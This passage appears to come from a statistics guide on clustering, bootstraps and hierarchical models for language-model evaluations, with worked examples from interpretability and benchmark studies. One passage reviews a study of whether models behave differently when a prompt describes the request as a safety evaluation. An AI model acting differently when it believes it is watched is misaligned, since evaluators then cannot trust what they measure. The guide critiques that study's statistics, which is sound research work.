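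The two guides differ on which correction to prefer. Cameron and Miller observed in 2015 that researchers were settling on CR2, while MacKinnon and colleagues favour the jackknife because it produced the fewest false positives in simulations, although it is sometimes too cautious. They also recommend a wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2022), a set of lecture slides, says that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters, and *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) says that researchers cannot know when they have enough clusters.

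Interpretability researchers have an advantage over economists because they can choose the cluster sizes. If each concept gets the same number of replies, the choice between the corrections doesn't matter for a plain detection rate. If the sizes differ, researchers can recompute the result with each concept left out in turn and report the range, which shows whether one concept dominates the result.

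### Software

Most statistics packages compute cluster-robust errors once the researcher names the column that identifies the cluster, but their defaults differ. Stata's ordinary regression command uses the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of clusters, while Cameron and Miller found that some related commands used 1.96 regardless of the number of clusters. With ten clusters, using 1.96 instead of the t value makes the interval 13% shorter. The Stata add-on summclust computes the jackknife version of cluster-robust errors and identifies influential clusters.

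The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. According to Inspect's documentation page *Scoring Metrics*, `stderr(cluster="concept")` computes a clustered standard error if every sample has a label named "concept". The function `ci()` accepts the same setting and returns an interval from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one.

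For yes/no scores, UK AISI recommends `ci_wilson()`, whose interval stays between 0% and 100%. The function converts the clustered error into an effective sample size. For an error of 13.2 points, the effective sample size is 0.42 × 0.58 / 0.132², or 14 trials, close to the 15 from the design effect. The documentation mentions a t distribution for `ci()` but not for `ci_wilson()`, so the Wilson interval may lack Anglin's second adjustment, for degrees of freedom. With few concepts, this may make the interval a little too narrow.

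Inspect calls repeated runs of a sample "epochs" and by default averages them before computing the error. If each of the ten concepts is one sample with 20 epochs, the ordinary `stderr()` works on ten averages and needs no cluster label. If each concept has several prompts, each pair of concept and prompt becomes its own sample, and the researcher has to add the label. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* warns that the function `frequency()`, which reports how often each category of answer occurs, instead counts every epoch as an independent observation. A researcher who uses its counts as n in a binomial formula will again get an error of 3.5 points, based on 200 trials.

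## The cluster bootstrap

A cluster-robust standard error requires a formula that turns residuals into a variance. Some results, such as the point at which a fitted curve crosses 50%, have no simple formula. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated simulation. The researcher treats the data as if they were the whole population, draws thousands of new datasets from them, calculates the result for each one, and measures how much the results vary.

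### Redrawing trials or redrawing concepts

The ordinary bootstrap redraws individual trials. For the ten-concept data, the researcher picks one of the 200 trials at random, puts it back, and repeats this until the new dataset has 200 trials. Some of the original trials appear several times and others not at all. Each pick has a 42% chance of being a detection, regardless of earlier picks, so the number of detections follows the binomial distribution. The standard error is therefore √(0.42 × 0.58 / 200), or 3.5 points, which matches the textbook formula. Drawing more datasets doesn't change this standard error. Nearly every dataset contains about 20 trials from each of the ten vectors, so none resembles a repetition with ten new concepts.

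The cluster bootstrap redraws whole clusters:

1. Draw ten vectors at random from A to J, with replacement.
2. Keep all 20 trials of each drawn vector. A vector drawn twice contributes its trials twice.
3. Recompute the result from the new dataset.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval, called the percentile interval.

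One draw might be A, A, C, E, F, F, H, H, I and J, which gives 75 detections in 200 trials, or 37.5%. About a third of the draws don't include A. Like the cluster-robust standard error, the method needs no estimate of ρ, because trials with the same vector always stay together.

The third step has to repeat the whole analysis. If the researcher chose the layer with the highest detection rate, they have to choose a layer again in the same way for each new dataset. If the analysis uses cluster labels, each copy of a vector drawn twice needs its own label, or the software will merge the copies into one large cluster.

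### Why the percentile interval is narrower than the t interval

For a plain average, we can calculate what the cluster bootstrap would give without running it. The ten detection rates have squared differences from their average that sum to 1.561, so

bootstrap standard error = √( sum of squared differences / k² ) = √( 1.561 / 100 ) = 12.5 points

The bootstrap standard error is the same as the cluster-robust standard error before its correction for few clusters. It needs the same correction, which raises it to 13.2 points. Drawing nine vectors instead of ten in each resample has the same effect.

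The percentile interval runs from about 18% to 67%, while the t interval runs from 12.2% to 71.8%. The percentile interval is 18% narrower, and more bootstrap draws would not close the gap. Part of the gap arises because the bootstrap standard error is 5% too small. The rest arises because the bootstrap results are nearly normally distributed, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie about 1.96 standard errors from the centre, whereas the t interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side.

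### Redrawing the replies as well

The nested bootstrap adds a step. After drawing a vector, the researcher also draws 20 replies with replacement from that vector's 20 replies. This seems more thorough, since new concepts would come with new replies, but it counts the randomness of the replies twice. The observed rates already differ partly because of luck in sampling, and the second draw adds the same amount of luck again:

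nested variance = 1.561 / 10² + 0.875 / (10² × 20) = 0.01561 + 0.00044

The 0.875 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten vectors. The standard error rises from 12.5 to 12.7 points. The increase is small here because the vectors differ so much. If there were many vectors and all had the same true rate, the nested bootstrap would give nearly double the correct variance.

The double counting can be useful when clusters look suspiciously alike. In the dataset where every vector had 8 or 9 detections, the cluster bootstrap gives an implausibly small standard error of 0.8 points. The nested bootstrap gives 3.6, close to the binomial figure of 3.5. In most other cases, it is enough to redraw the highest level and keep everything below it.

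Redrawing only the replies, while keeping all ten vectors in every dataset, gives 2.1 points. This bootstrap is right for a claim about vectors A to J alone, although it treats the rates of H, I and J as exactly zero.

### Concepts crossed with prompts

When every concept runs with every prompt and the claim covers new concepts and new prompts, the researcher can redraw the concepts and the prompts separately. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies this method. To find how many times a combination counts, the researcher multiplies the number of times its concept was drawn by the number of times its prompt was drawn. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), if a participant is drawn twice and a test item three times, each of that participant's answers to that item enters the new dataset six times.

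Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for crossed data, as Owen and Eckles (2011) report in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*. He also showed that resampling rows and columns separately overstates the variance, though usually only a little. Owen extended that result to tables with many gaps and unequal variances, and Owen and Eckles developed a version of the method for more than two crossed factors.

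The overstatement also comes from double counting. Part of each result is specific to one combination of concept and prompt. That part affects the concept averages, the prompt averages and the combinations themselves, so the crossed bootstrap counts it three times.

For the earlier table of ten concepts and four prompts, the crossed bootstrap gives

crossed variance = 0.0156 (concepts) + 0.0030 (prompts) + 0.0004 (combinations) = 0.0190

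The standard error is 13.8 points, below the 14.4 from the analysis of variance, even though the method should overstate it. With only four prompts and ten concepts, having few clusters lowers the standard error by more than the triple counting raises it. If the researcher instead draws nine concepts and three prompts each time, that downward bias disappears and the standard error is 14.8 points, slightly too large, as expected in theory.

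For large, sparse datasets, Owen found that the excess is twice the variance from an ordinary bootstrap, and suggested subtracting it. Subtracting it would be a mistake in a small table. An ordinary bootstrap of the 40 combinations has a standard error of 6.8 points, mostly because the concepts really differ, and subtracting twice its variance would leave a standard error of only 9.9 points.

### Studentized intervals and the wild cluster bootstrap

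Two other versions address the problem of few clusters directly. The first is the studentized bootstrap, which computes a standard error inside every new dataset as well as the result itself:

t* = (new result − original result) / standard error in the new dataset

The percentiles of t* replace the fixed multiplier of 1.96 or 2.26. If the standard error is unreliable, t* will sometimes be very large, so the interval becomes wider. The method needs a usable standard error from every new dataset, and it can fail when some datasets contain almost no detections.

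The wild cluster bootstrap, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend as a routine check, keeps all the clusters and changes the signs of their residuals. To test whether the true detection rate could be 70%, we subtract 70% from each vector's rate, which gives, for example, +30 points for A, −10 for D and −70 for H. If the true average were 70% and the rates were symmetric around it, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Ten vectors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, and in 70 of them the average is at least as far from 70% as the observed 42%. The p-value is 70 / 1,024, or 0.07, so the data don't rule out a rate of 70%, although the percentile interval excludes it.

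Repeating this test for every possible rate gives an interval of 10% to 72.5%, close to the t interval. Five clusters give only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and a test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters. With many clusters, a random sample of the patterns is enough. The method also works for regression coefficients, its main use in economics.

### When the bootstrap is worth using

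The bootstrap offers no advantage over the t interval for the average of equal-sized clusters. It is more useful for results that aren't simple averages, such as ratios, AUROCs and rankings. In a ratio such as the share of claimed detections that name the right concept, both the numerator and the denominator vary between datasets. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random injected trial higher than a random control trial. Each trial affects it through comparisons with many others, so there is no simple residual to add up. For a ranking, the researcher can count how often the order changes across resampled datasets. The bootstrap works badly for a maximum, such as the detection rate of the easiest concept in a population, because no resampled dataset can contain a concept easier than the easiest one observed.

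METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the bootstrap for a fitted curve. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes half the time. As METR (2026) explained in March, each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. METR then fits the curve

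probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate. To compute the interval, METR resamples families, then tasks within each sampled family, then attempts at each sampled task, and then recalculates the weights and refits the curve.

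The intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and they are wider for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that the model could already do most of the very long ones.

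The upper end of the interval depends on the few of the 80 families that contain long tasks. If a draw leaves out most of the long tasks that a model failed, the fitted curve can stay above 50% beyond the longest task in the suite. No task in that suite took more than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

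More attempts at the same tasks would not have helped much. According to METR's results page, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The remedy is to add more long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

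A bootstrap also repeats any mistake in the analysis. Until March 2026, an unintended penalty in METR's curve fitting raised the estimates for recent models. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%, but the error could not have shown up in the intervals because it affected the fit to every redrawn dataset. The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

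### Three templates, five pairs of models and twenty items

The table shows how the number of clusters limits each method. The third column applies to the average of equal-sized clusters.

| Clusters | Different datasets the cluster bootstrap can draw | Width of percentile interval compared with t interval | Smallest possible p-value, wild cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 37% | 0.25 |
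| 4 | 35 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 126 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 82% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 69 billion | 91% | 0.000002 |

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) had three or four clusters at the top level. Dahiya and Blondin studied how small language models learn to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John", the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that certain attention heads, components that move information between words, caused this. In four models, they replaced the output of these heads with an average from other prompts and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the right name. They measured the shift in two ways, against the repeated name alone and against an unrelated third name as well.

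Dahiya and Blondin built their test sentences by filling a few templates with different names. When they resampled only the items, each a pair of names, all eight intervals were above zero. Resampling templates first and then items within them made the intervals 1.4 to 3.5 times as wide, and two of the eight then included zero. They report both sets of intervals and caution that the wider ones are based on very few templates.

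Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow. With three templates, one bootstrap draw in 27 (3.7%) consists entirely of the template with the smallest effect. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% percentile interval is roughly that template's average, and the upper end is roughly the average of the template with the largest effect. Three random templates all fall on the same side of the population median a quarter of the time, so an interval from the lowest to the highest contains the median only 75% of the time. A t interval based on the three averages would be 2.5 to 2.9 times as wide.

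As a rough check, we can widen the published intervals for the shift against the repeated name by a factor of 2.5. Among the three models with three templates, two intervals would still barely exclude zero, and the third would include it. The fourth model had four templates and an interval of 0.004 to 0.362, which would include zero after almost any widening. All four estimates are positive, which supports the direction of the effect, but we can't tell much from the intervals about how large it would be with new templates.

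A second experiment in the paper used six to eight templates. Dahiya and Blondin write that the nested intervals widened less because of this, but their tables show nested intervals 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide as the item-based intervals, which is no clear improvement. Even a smaller ratio would not have been reassuring, because too few templates can also make the nested interval too narrow.

In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 940,000 short exchanges in which one model replies to another, but one of their tests had only five clusters, each a different pairing of models. Redrawing pairings and then exchanges made the 95% intervals about 1.5 times as wide as redrawing exchanges alone.

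That figure is hard to interpret, because a nested bootstrap counts the variation between exchanges twice. For an average over five large clusters, its intervals would typically be about 1.3 times as wide as ones that ignore pairings, even if the pairings didn't differ at all. It also doesn't correct for having only five pairings. If the result behaves like an average, removing the double counting and using a t interval would make the intervals about 1.8 times as wide as the ones that ignore pairings.

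With twenty clusters, the bootstrap should be close to the t interval, but it can still fail if most clusters contain no relevant events. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation. They compared two versions of OLMo-3, one before and one after the training that turns it into an assistant. They collected 84 responses to each of 20 requests across the two versions, partly to test whether this training changed the effect of the evaluation wording on harmful answers.

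The cluster-robust test gave a p-value of 0.025. Burnat and Davidson then resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times, and the studentized bootstrap gave 0.18. They attribute the difference to unstable standard errors in datasets with very few harmful answers, a known weakness of the method, and keep 0.025 as their main result. They also point out that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resampled datasets.

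They have good reason to distrust the 0.18, but the 0.025 has a similar weakness. The assistant version gave only 48 harmful answers in 840 responses. These came from eight of the 20 requests, and one request produced 29 of them. About 36% of the redrawn datasets leave that request out. The original standard error depends on the same few requests. The 0.025 also comes from a normal curve, and a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would give about 0.04. The 99.5% comes from a percentile argument, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard error. The data suggest a direction for the effect but don't establish that it would hold for new requests.

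The software also failed to fit the model in 26 of the 1,000 datasets, and Burnat and Davidson left these out. The failures occurred where harmful answers were nearly absent from part of the data, so they were not a random subset. One tail of a 95% interval holds only 25 of 1,000 draws, so leaving out 26 is enough to move an endpoint. Counting all 26 as extreme results would raise the studentized p-value from 0.18 to about 0.20.

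Refusals were far more common than harmful answers, and the two tests gave similar p-values for them, 0.050 and 0.062. Even so, the percentile interval for refusals, 0.04 to 1.03, excludes zero, while the studentized test is not significant.

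## Hierarchical Bayesian and mixed models

Unlike the bootstrap and the cluster-robust formulas, a hierarchical model makes an assumption about how detection rates are spread across concepts. It gives each concept its own rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, which the researcher estimates. With this assumption, the researcher can calculate an interval for the average rate, an estimate for each concept and a forecast for untested concepts.

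### One rate per concept

The beta-binomial model describes in four steps how data like the ten-concept dataset could arise:

1. There is an overall rate θ, the average detection rate across all concepts.
2. A concentration parameter d sets how closely the concepts' rates gather around θ.
3. Each concept draws its own rate from the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).
4. The number of detections in a concept's m replies follows a binomial distribution with that rate.

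The intraclass correlation in this model is ρ = 1 / (1 + d). If d is large, all concepts have nearly the same rate. If d is close to zero, almost every concept is either always detected or never detected.

We observe only the counts, so the probability of a count has to average over all the rates the concept could have had:

probability of y detections in m replies = C(m, y) × B(y + dθ, m − y + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ))

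C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y replies out of m, and B is the beta function, which statistics software can compute. Multiplying the ten concepts' probabilities gives the likelihood, which measures how well given values of θ and d fit the data.

We can make a quick estimate from the figures already calculated, an average rate of 0.42 and a ρ of 0.647. These give a d of 0.353 / 0.647, or 0.55, so the concepts' rates follow Beta(0.23, 0.32). A Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 is U-shaped, with peaks at 0% and 100%. Under this distribution, 32% of new concepts would have a detection rate below 5%, and 18% would have a rate above 95%. Only about 8% would have a rate within ten percentage points of the 42% average, so that average is a poor description of how often the model detects any one concept. Ten vectors are too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but the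 U shape is fairly stable and remains if we leave out any one vector.

### Fitting the model by importance sampling

The quick estimate has no interval. To get one, Bowyer and colleagues put priors on both parameters, Beta(1, 1) for θ and Gamma(1, 1) for d. The first treats all rates as equally likely. The second is a curve that falls steadily from zero and has a mean of 1. They then fit the model by importance sampling:

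1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
2. Calculate the likelihood of the data for each pair, and use it as the pair's weight.
3. Redraw 10,000 values of θ from the list, with replacement, choosing each in proportion to its weight.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn values as the ends of the 95% interval.

The interval is about θ, so it describes concepts in general. The whole procedure takes about ten lines of Python.

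The data from the ten vectors are enough to establish that the vectors differ a lot, but not to determine by how much. With θ at 0.42, a pair with d = 0.55 gets about 200,000 times the weight of a pair with d = 5 (ρ = 0.17), but only 1.6 times the weight of a pair with d = 1 (ρ = 0.5).

The prior on d favours high values of ρ. Half of its draws have a ρ above 0.59, and fewer than 2% have a ρ below 0.2. That suits the ten vectors, but not the dataset in which every vector had 8 or 9 detections, where the likelihood favours a very large d. On average, only one of the 10,000 draws has a d above 9, so the result would depend on a few draws and the interval would be too wide. The coverage tests don't reveal this problem, because Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of θ but always drew d from Gamma(1, 1). A simple alternative is to draw ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set d to 1/ρ − 1.

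### Partial pooling

The model also estimates each concept's own rate. If we hold θ and d fixed, the estimate for a concept with y detections in m replies is

estimated rate = (y + dθ) / (m + d)

This is a weighted average of the concept's observed rate, which has weight m / (m + d), and the overall rate. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It lies between complete pooling, which gives all ten vectors the same 42%, and no pooling, which estimates each vector's rate from its own results alone.

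With d at 0.55 and 20 replies per vector, pooling changes the estimates little. Vector H, with no detections, gets an estimate of 1.1% instead of 0%. With one reply per vector, a vector's estimate would be 15% after a miss and about 80% after a detection. Pooling would also be stronger if the vectors were more alike. With d at 5 and 20 replies, vector H's estimate would be 8.4%.

The adjustment is most useful when some clusters have far fewer trials than others. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes to stop testing each question as soon as the model's behaviour on it is clear, so the number of trials varies widely between questions. The paper uses partial pooling to keep the overall estimate stable.

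Pooling isn't always appropriate. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a fixed set of prompts and gives each one a separate Beta prior, so results on one prompt don't affect the estimate for another. This suits claims about those prompts alone, but the statistical model has no shared distribution from which to predict results on a new prompt.

Researchers can use the data to help choose between modeling tasks separately and pooling them partially. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had the internet on five biology tasks. The researchers fitted the data both ways and chose partial pooling because it better predicted observations left out of the fit.

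### Concepts crossed with prompts

The beta-binomial model handles only one kind of cluster. When concepts are crossed with prompts, researchers usually work with log-odds. If p is the detection rate, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Rates of 12%, 50% and 88% have log-odds of about −2, 0 and 2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so we can add up effects without getting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

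For concept c and prompt j, the full model is

detections ~ Binomial(m, p for this concept and prompt)

log-odds of p = μ + a(c) + b(j)

a(c) ~ Normal(0, σ_concept)

b(j) ~ Normal(0, σ_prompt)

The intercept μ is the log-odds for a concept and a prompt both in the middle of their distributions. Each concept has an effect a(c), which applies under every prompt, and each prompt has an effect b(j), which applies to every concept. These are called random effects because the model treats them as draws from a distribution. A model that combines them with fixed quantities such as μ is called a mixed model. If the replies for a particular concept and prompt might differ from what the two effects predict, the researcher can add a third random effect for the combination.

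A Bayesian version also needs priors, for example

μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5)

σ_concept, σ_prompt ~ HalfNormal(2)

HalfNormal(2) is the positive half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2. The R package lme4 fits the same model without priors, by maximum likelihood, using the formula `cbind(detections, misses) ~ 1 + (1 | concept) + (1 | prompt)`.

The log-odds scale suits the earlier table of ten concepts and four prompts. Between Prompt 1 and Prompt 4, detections of vector D fall from 5 in 5 to 1 in 5, while A stays at 5 and H stays at 0. A single shift in log-odds can explain all three results, even though the rates make the prompts seem to affect only some concepts. The same shift changes a rate near 0% or 100% much less than one near 50%. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 88%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.9%.

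Interpretability researchers already use mixed models. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) changed a language model's activations by varying amounts and measured how its judgements shifted. For judgements on a continuous scale, the analysis included a random intercept for each stimulus, which allows baseline judgements to differ between stimuli but assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every stimulus.

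### Typical concept and average rate

Converting the intercept back to a percentage gives the detection rate of the median concept, but researchers often mistakenly report it as the average detection rate. Suppose μ is −1 and σ_concept is 3, and ignore the prompts. The median concept then has a detection rate of 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, while the average rate over all concepts is about 38%.

A concept one standard deviation above the middle has log-odds of 2 and a rate of 88%, which is 61 points higher than the typical concept. A concept one standard deviation below has log-odds of −4 and a rate of 2%, which is only 25 points lower. The gains outweigh the losses, so the average is higher than the typical rate. When the typical rate is above 50%, the average is lower. A good approximation is

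log-odds of the average rate ≈ μ / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

With random effects for both concepts and prompts, σ² is the sum of the two variances. In a Bayesian fit, the researcher can instead simulate many new concepts from each posterior draw of the parameters and average their rates. The percentiles of those averages across draws give the interval. The beta-binomial model doesn't need this averaging, because its θ is already the average rate.

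Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly. The 42% from the ten vectors is an average, so a mixed model's estimate of 27% for similar data doesn't necessarily conflict with it. The same distinction applies to odds ratios. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) used a mixed model to compare language models' accuracy on school maths problems and on variants of those problems, with a random intercept for each problem template. The resulting odds ratios apply within a template. If the template intercepts had a standard deviation of 3 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of 2 within every template would correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two average accuracies.

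### Four models for benchmark data

Researchers have built several models of this kind for benchmarks, and the same models apply to concept injection with concepts in place of questions. The most general is the UK AI Security Institute's framework, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) fits a beta-binomial model to an image benchmark. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for inferring clusters from the text of the prompts when nobody has labelled them. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues uses generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model above.

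| Source | Data | Model | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Outcomes labelled by AI model, domain, task and so on | Logistic or beta-binomial, with a level for each label | Posterior for every level, and a score for comparing statistical models |
| Longjohn and colleagues | Correct answers per task | Beta-binomial, separately for each AI model | Average accuracy over the tasks, and rankings |
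| Llewellyn and colleagues | Text of the prompts, and successes per prompt | Unknown number of clusters, with one rate per cluster | Average over clusters, and number of clusters |
| Keller and colleagues | Answers of 22 AI models to the questions of three benchmarks | Generalized linear mixed model | Generalized accuracy, question difficulties, and variance between and within questions |

HiBayES fits its models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The plain average over all questions is 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance halfway between the two domains, which changes the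 estimand from performance on the average question to performance on the average domain.

In their framework, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models perform equally well if one model's 95% interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because both intervals are wide when there is very little data, so one can easily lie inside the other even if the models differ a lot. Claiming equality requires an interval for the difference that contains only negligible values.

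Longjohn and colleagues report very narrow intervals. For the best of the 16 image models, accuracy averaged over 19 tasks was 68.0%, with an 83.4% interval of 67.7% to 68.2%. A bootstrap of the test images gave almost the same interval, 67.8% to 68.1%. Both intervals describe performance on these 19 tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the right quantity is the mean of the common Beta distribution, which is part of the same fitted model. The interval for that mean would have to account for having seen only 19 tasks.

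Llewellyn and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group prompts with similar embeddings. They treat the number of groups as unknown, with a prior expectation of about half as many groups as prompts, and use importance sampling to give more weight to groupings that explain the observed successes well. All prompts in a group share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. In tests of two small language models on four sets of adversarial prompts, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

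Many intervals became narrower, though one might expect them to widen. For prompts that try to make the model Mamba-2.8B print terminal control codes, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40%, and the new one was 24% to 28%. The statistical model gives the groups' rates no common distribution, so it doesn't pool between groups, and its interval describes the average over these groups, not over new ones. The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty about the grouping. A second way of measuring similarity gave 25% to 26%, and groups labelled by people gave 20%, with an interval too narrow to show at two decimal places. The method is useful for finding related prompts, but its interval doesn't suit a claim about prompts in general.

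The mixed models in the NIST report gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also estimated the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' performance. In concept injection, the same kind of estimates would rank concepts by how hard they are to detect, and an unexpected ranking could reveal a faulty vector.

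### Priors when there are few clusters

The most common objection to Bayesian methods is that the researcher chooses the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the choice is at least explicit, so others can criticise it, and that treating every performance level as equally likely is often unreasonable too. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors on performance so that the data determine the result. Both replies work well for the average rate, about which even a small dataset holds a lot of information, but less well for the variance between clusters.

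Even if we knew the effect of every tested prompt exactly, a few prompts would give only a rough estimate of σ_prompt, the standard deviation of effects across prompts in general. The 95% interval for σ_prompt would run from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate with two prompts, from 0.6 to 3.7 times with four, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. With 500, it would extend about 6% on either side of the estimate. With few prompts, the prior therefore largely determines the estimate of σ_prompt, and so the width of the interval for the average rate.

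In the HiBayES example with two domains, the prior on the standard deviation between domains is HalfNormal(0.1), which gives a 95% probability that it is below 0.2. The accuracies in the two domains, 47% and 84%, are 1.8 apart in log-odds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3. A t interval based on two domains would cover nearly everything from 0% to 100%. Any useful interval for domains in general therefore has to come from the prior, and this prior gives far too little probability to large differences between domains.

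Priors that look vague can also be strong. Longjohn and colleagues give each of the two Beta parameters a prior with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. This puts most of the prior probability on values of their sum, d, in the thousands, for which all tasks have practically the same accuracy. With between 711 and 73,728 test images per task, there could be enough data to outweigh this prior, but there might not be with ten concepts and one or two replies per concept.

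In a simulated example from the same paper, the prior determines the conclusion. Model B is truly better than model A on one of three tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, but the Bayesian interval excludes it, and the paper presents this as an advantage. However, the priors centre on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, and each carries as much weight as 4,000 earlier answers. If both models had scored the same on every task, these priors would have put B about 1.2 points ahead, with an interval that excludes zero.

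A researcher with no earlier experiments to draw on might ask a language model for a prior. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) explains that asking one model many times helps little because its answers share the same bias. The uncertainty therefore can't fall below the variance between models divided by the number of models asked. Asking a second company's model didn't provide independent evidence either. On two test problems, its estimates correlated with the first model's at 0.985 and 0.991, about as highly as repeated answers from one model correlate with each other.

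For concept injection, a sensible prior on σ_concept has to allow values of 3 or more, because published detection rates run from 0% to 100%. For prompts, it is safest to use more of them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends crossed random effects for experiments on language models and advises treating results as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than about five clusters.

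### Normal effects and two-peaked rates

The logistic model can accommodate the two peaks in the ten detection rates, at 0% and 100%, even though a normal distribution has only one peak. The model applies the normal distribution to the log-odds, and converting these back to rates compresses both tails toward 0% and 100%. With μ at −1 and σ_concept at 3, about 26% of concepts have rates below 5% and about 9% have rates above 95%. When μ is 0, the distribution of rates has two peaks whenever σ_concept exceeds 1.4.

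The objection is stronger when some concepts are truly undetectable. A rate of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so each additional reply without a detection lowers the concept's estimated effect and raises σ_concept. A beta-binomial model handles these concepts better, because a U-shaped Beta distribution puts much of its probability very close to 0% and 100%.

Luettgau and colleagues found this kind of data in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 practical tasks for AI assistants. Most tasks were either always or never solved, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial model with normal task effects. This supports using the beta-binomial, but some of the improvement could have come from a difference other than the shape of the distribution. The beta-binomial also allowed a task to be easy for one AI model and hard for another, while the binomial model gave each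 task a single effect shared by all four AI models.

A researcher who doubts the normality assumption can still use the mixed model for the estimate and compute the interval with a cluster bootstrap. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* did this by resampling the question templates 2,000 times and refitting the model each time.

### Fits that fail

Software sometimes can't fit a mixed model. The usual sign is a singular fit, in which some variance is estimated as zero. In the dataset where every vector had 8 or 9 detections, maximum likelihood would estimate σ_concept as zero, and the interval would shrink to the ordinary binomial one. But ten vectors are too few to rule out differences between concepts. A Bayesian fit is more sensible here because it averages over all plausible values of σ_concept instead of picking the best one.

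Researchers often respond to a singular fit by simplifying the mixed model. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) studied how language models translate when instructions conflict with what they have learned about a word. Two mixed models that let the effects differ between language models gave singular fits, so the paper reports a simpler one and publishes the diagnostics of the two that failed. Publishing them is good practice, since the simpler one assumes the effects are the same for every language model, and its intervals will be too narrow if they aren't.

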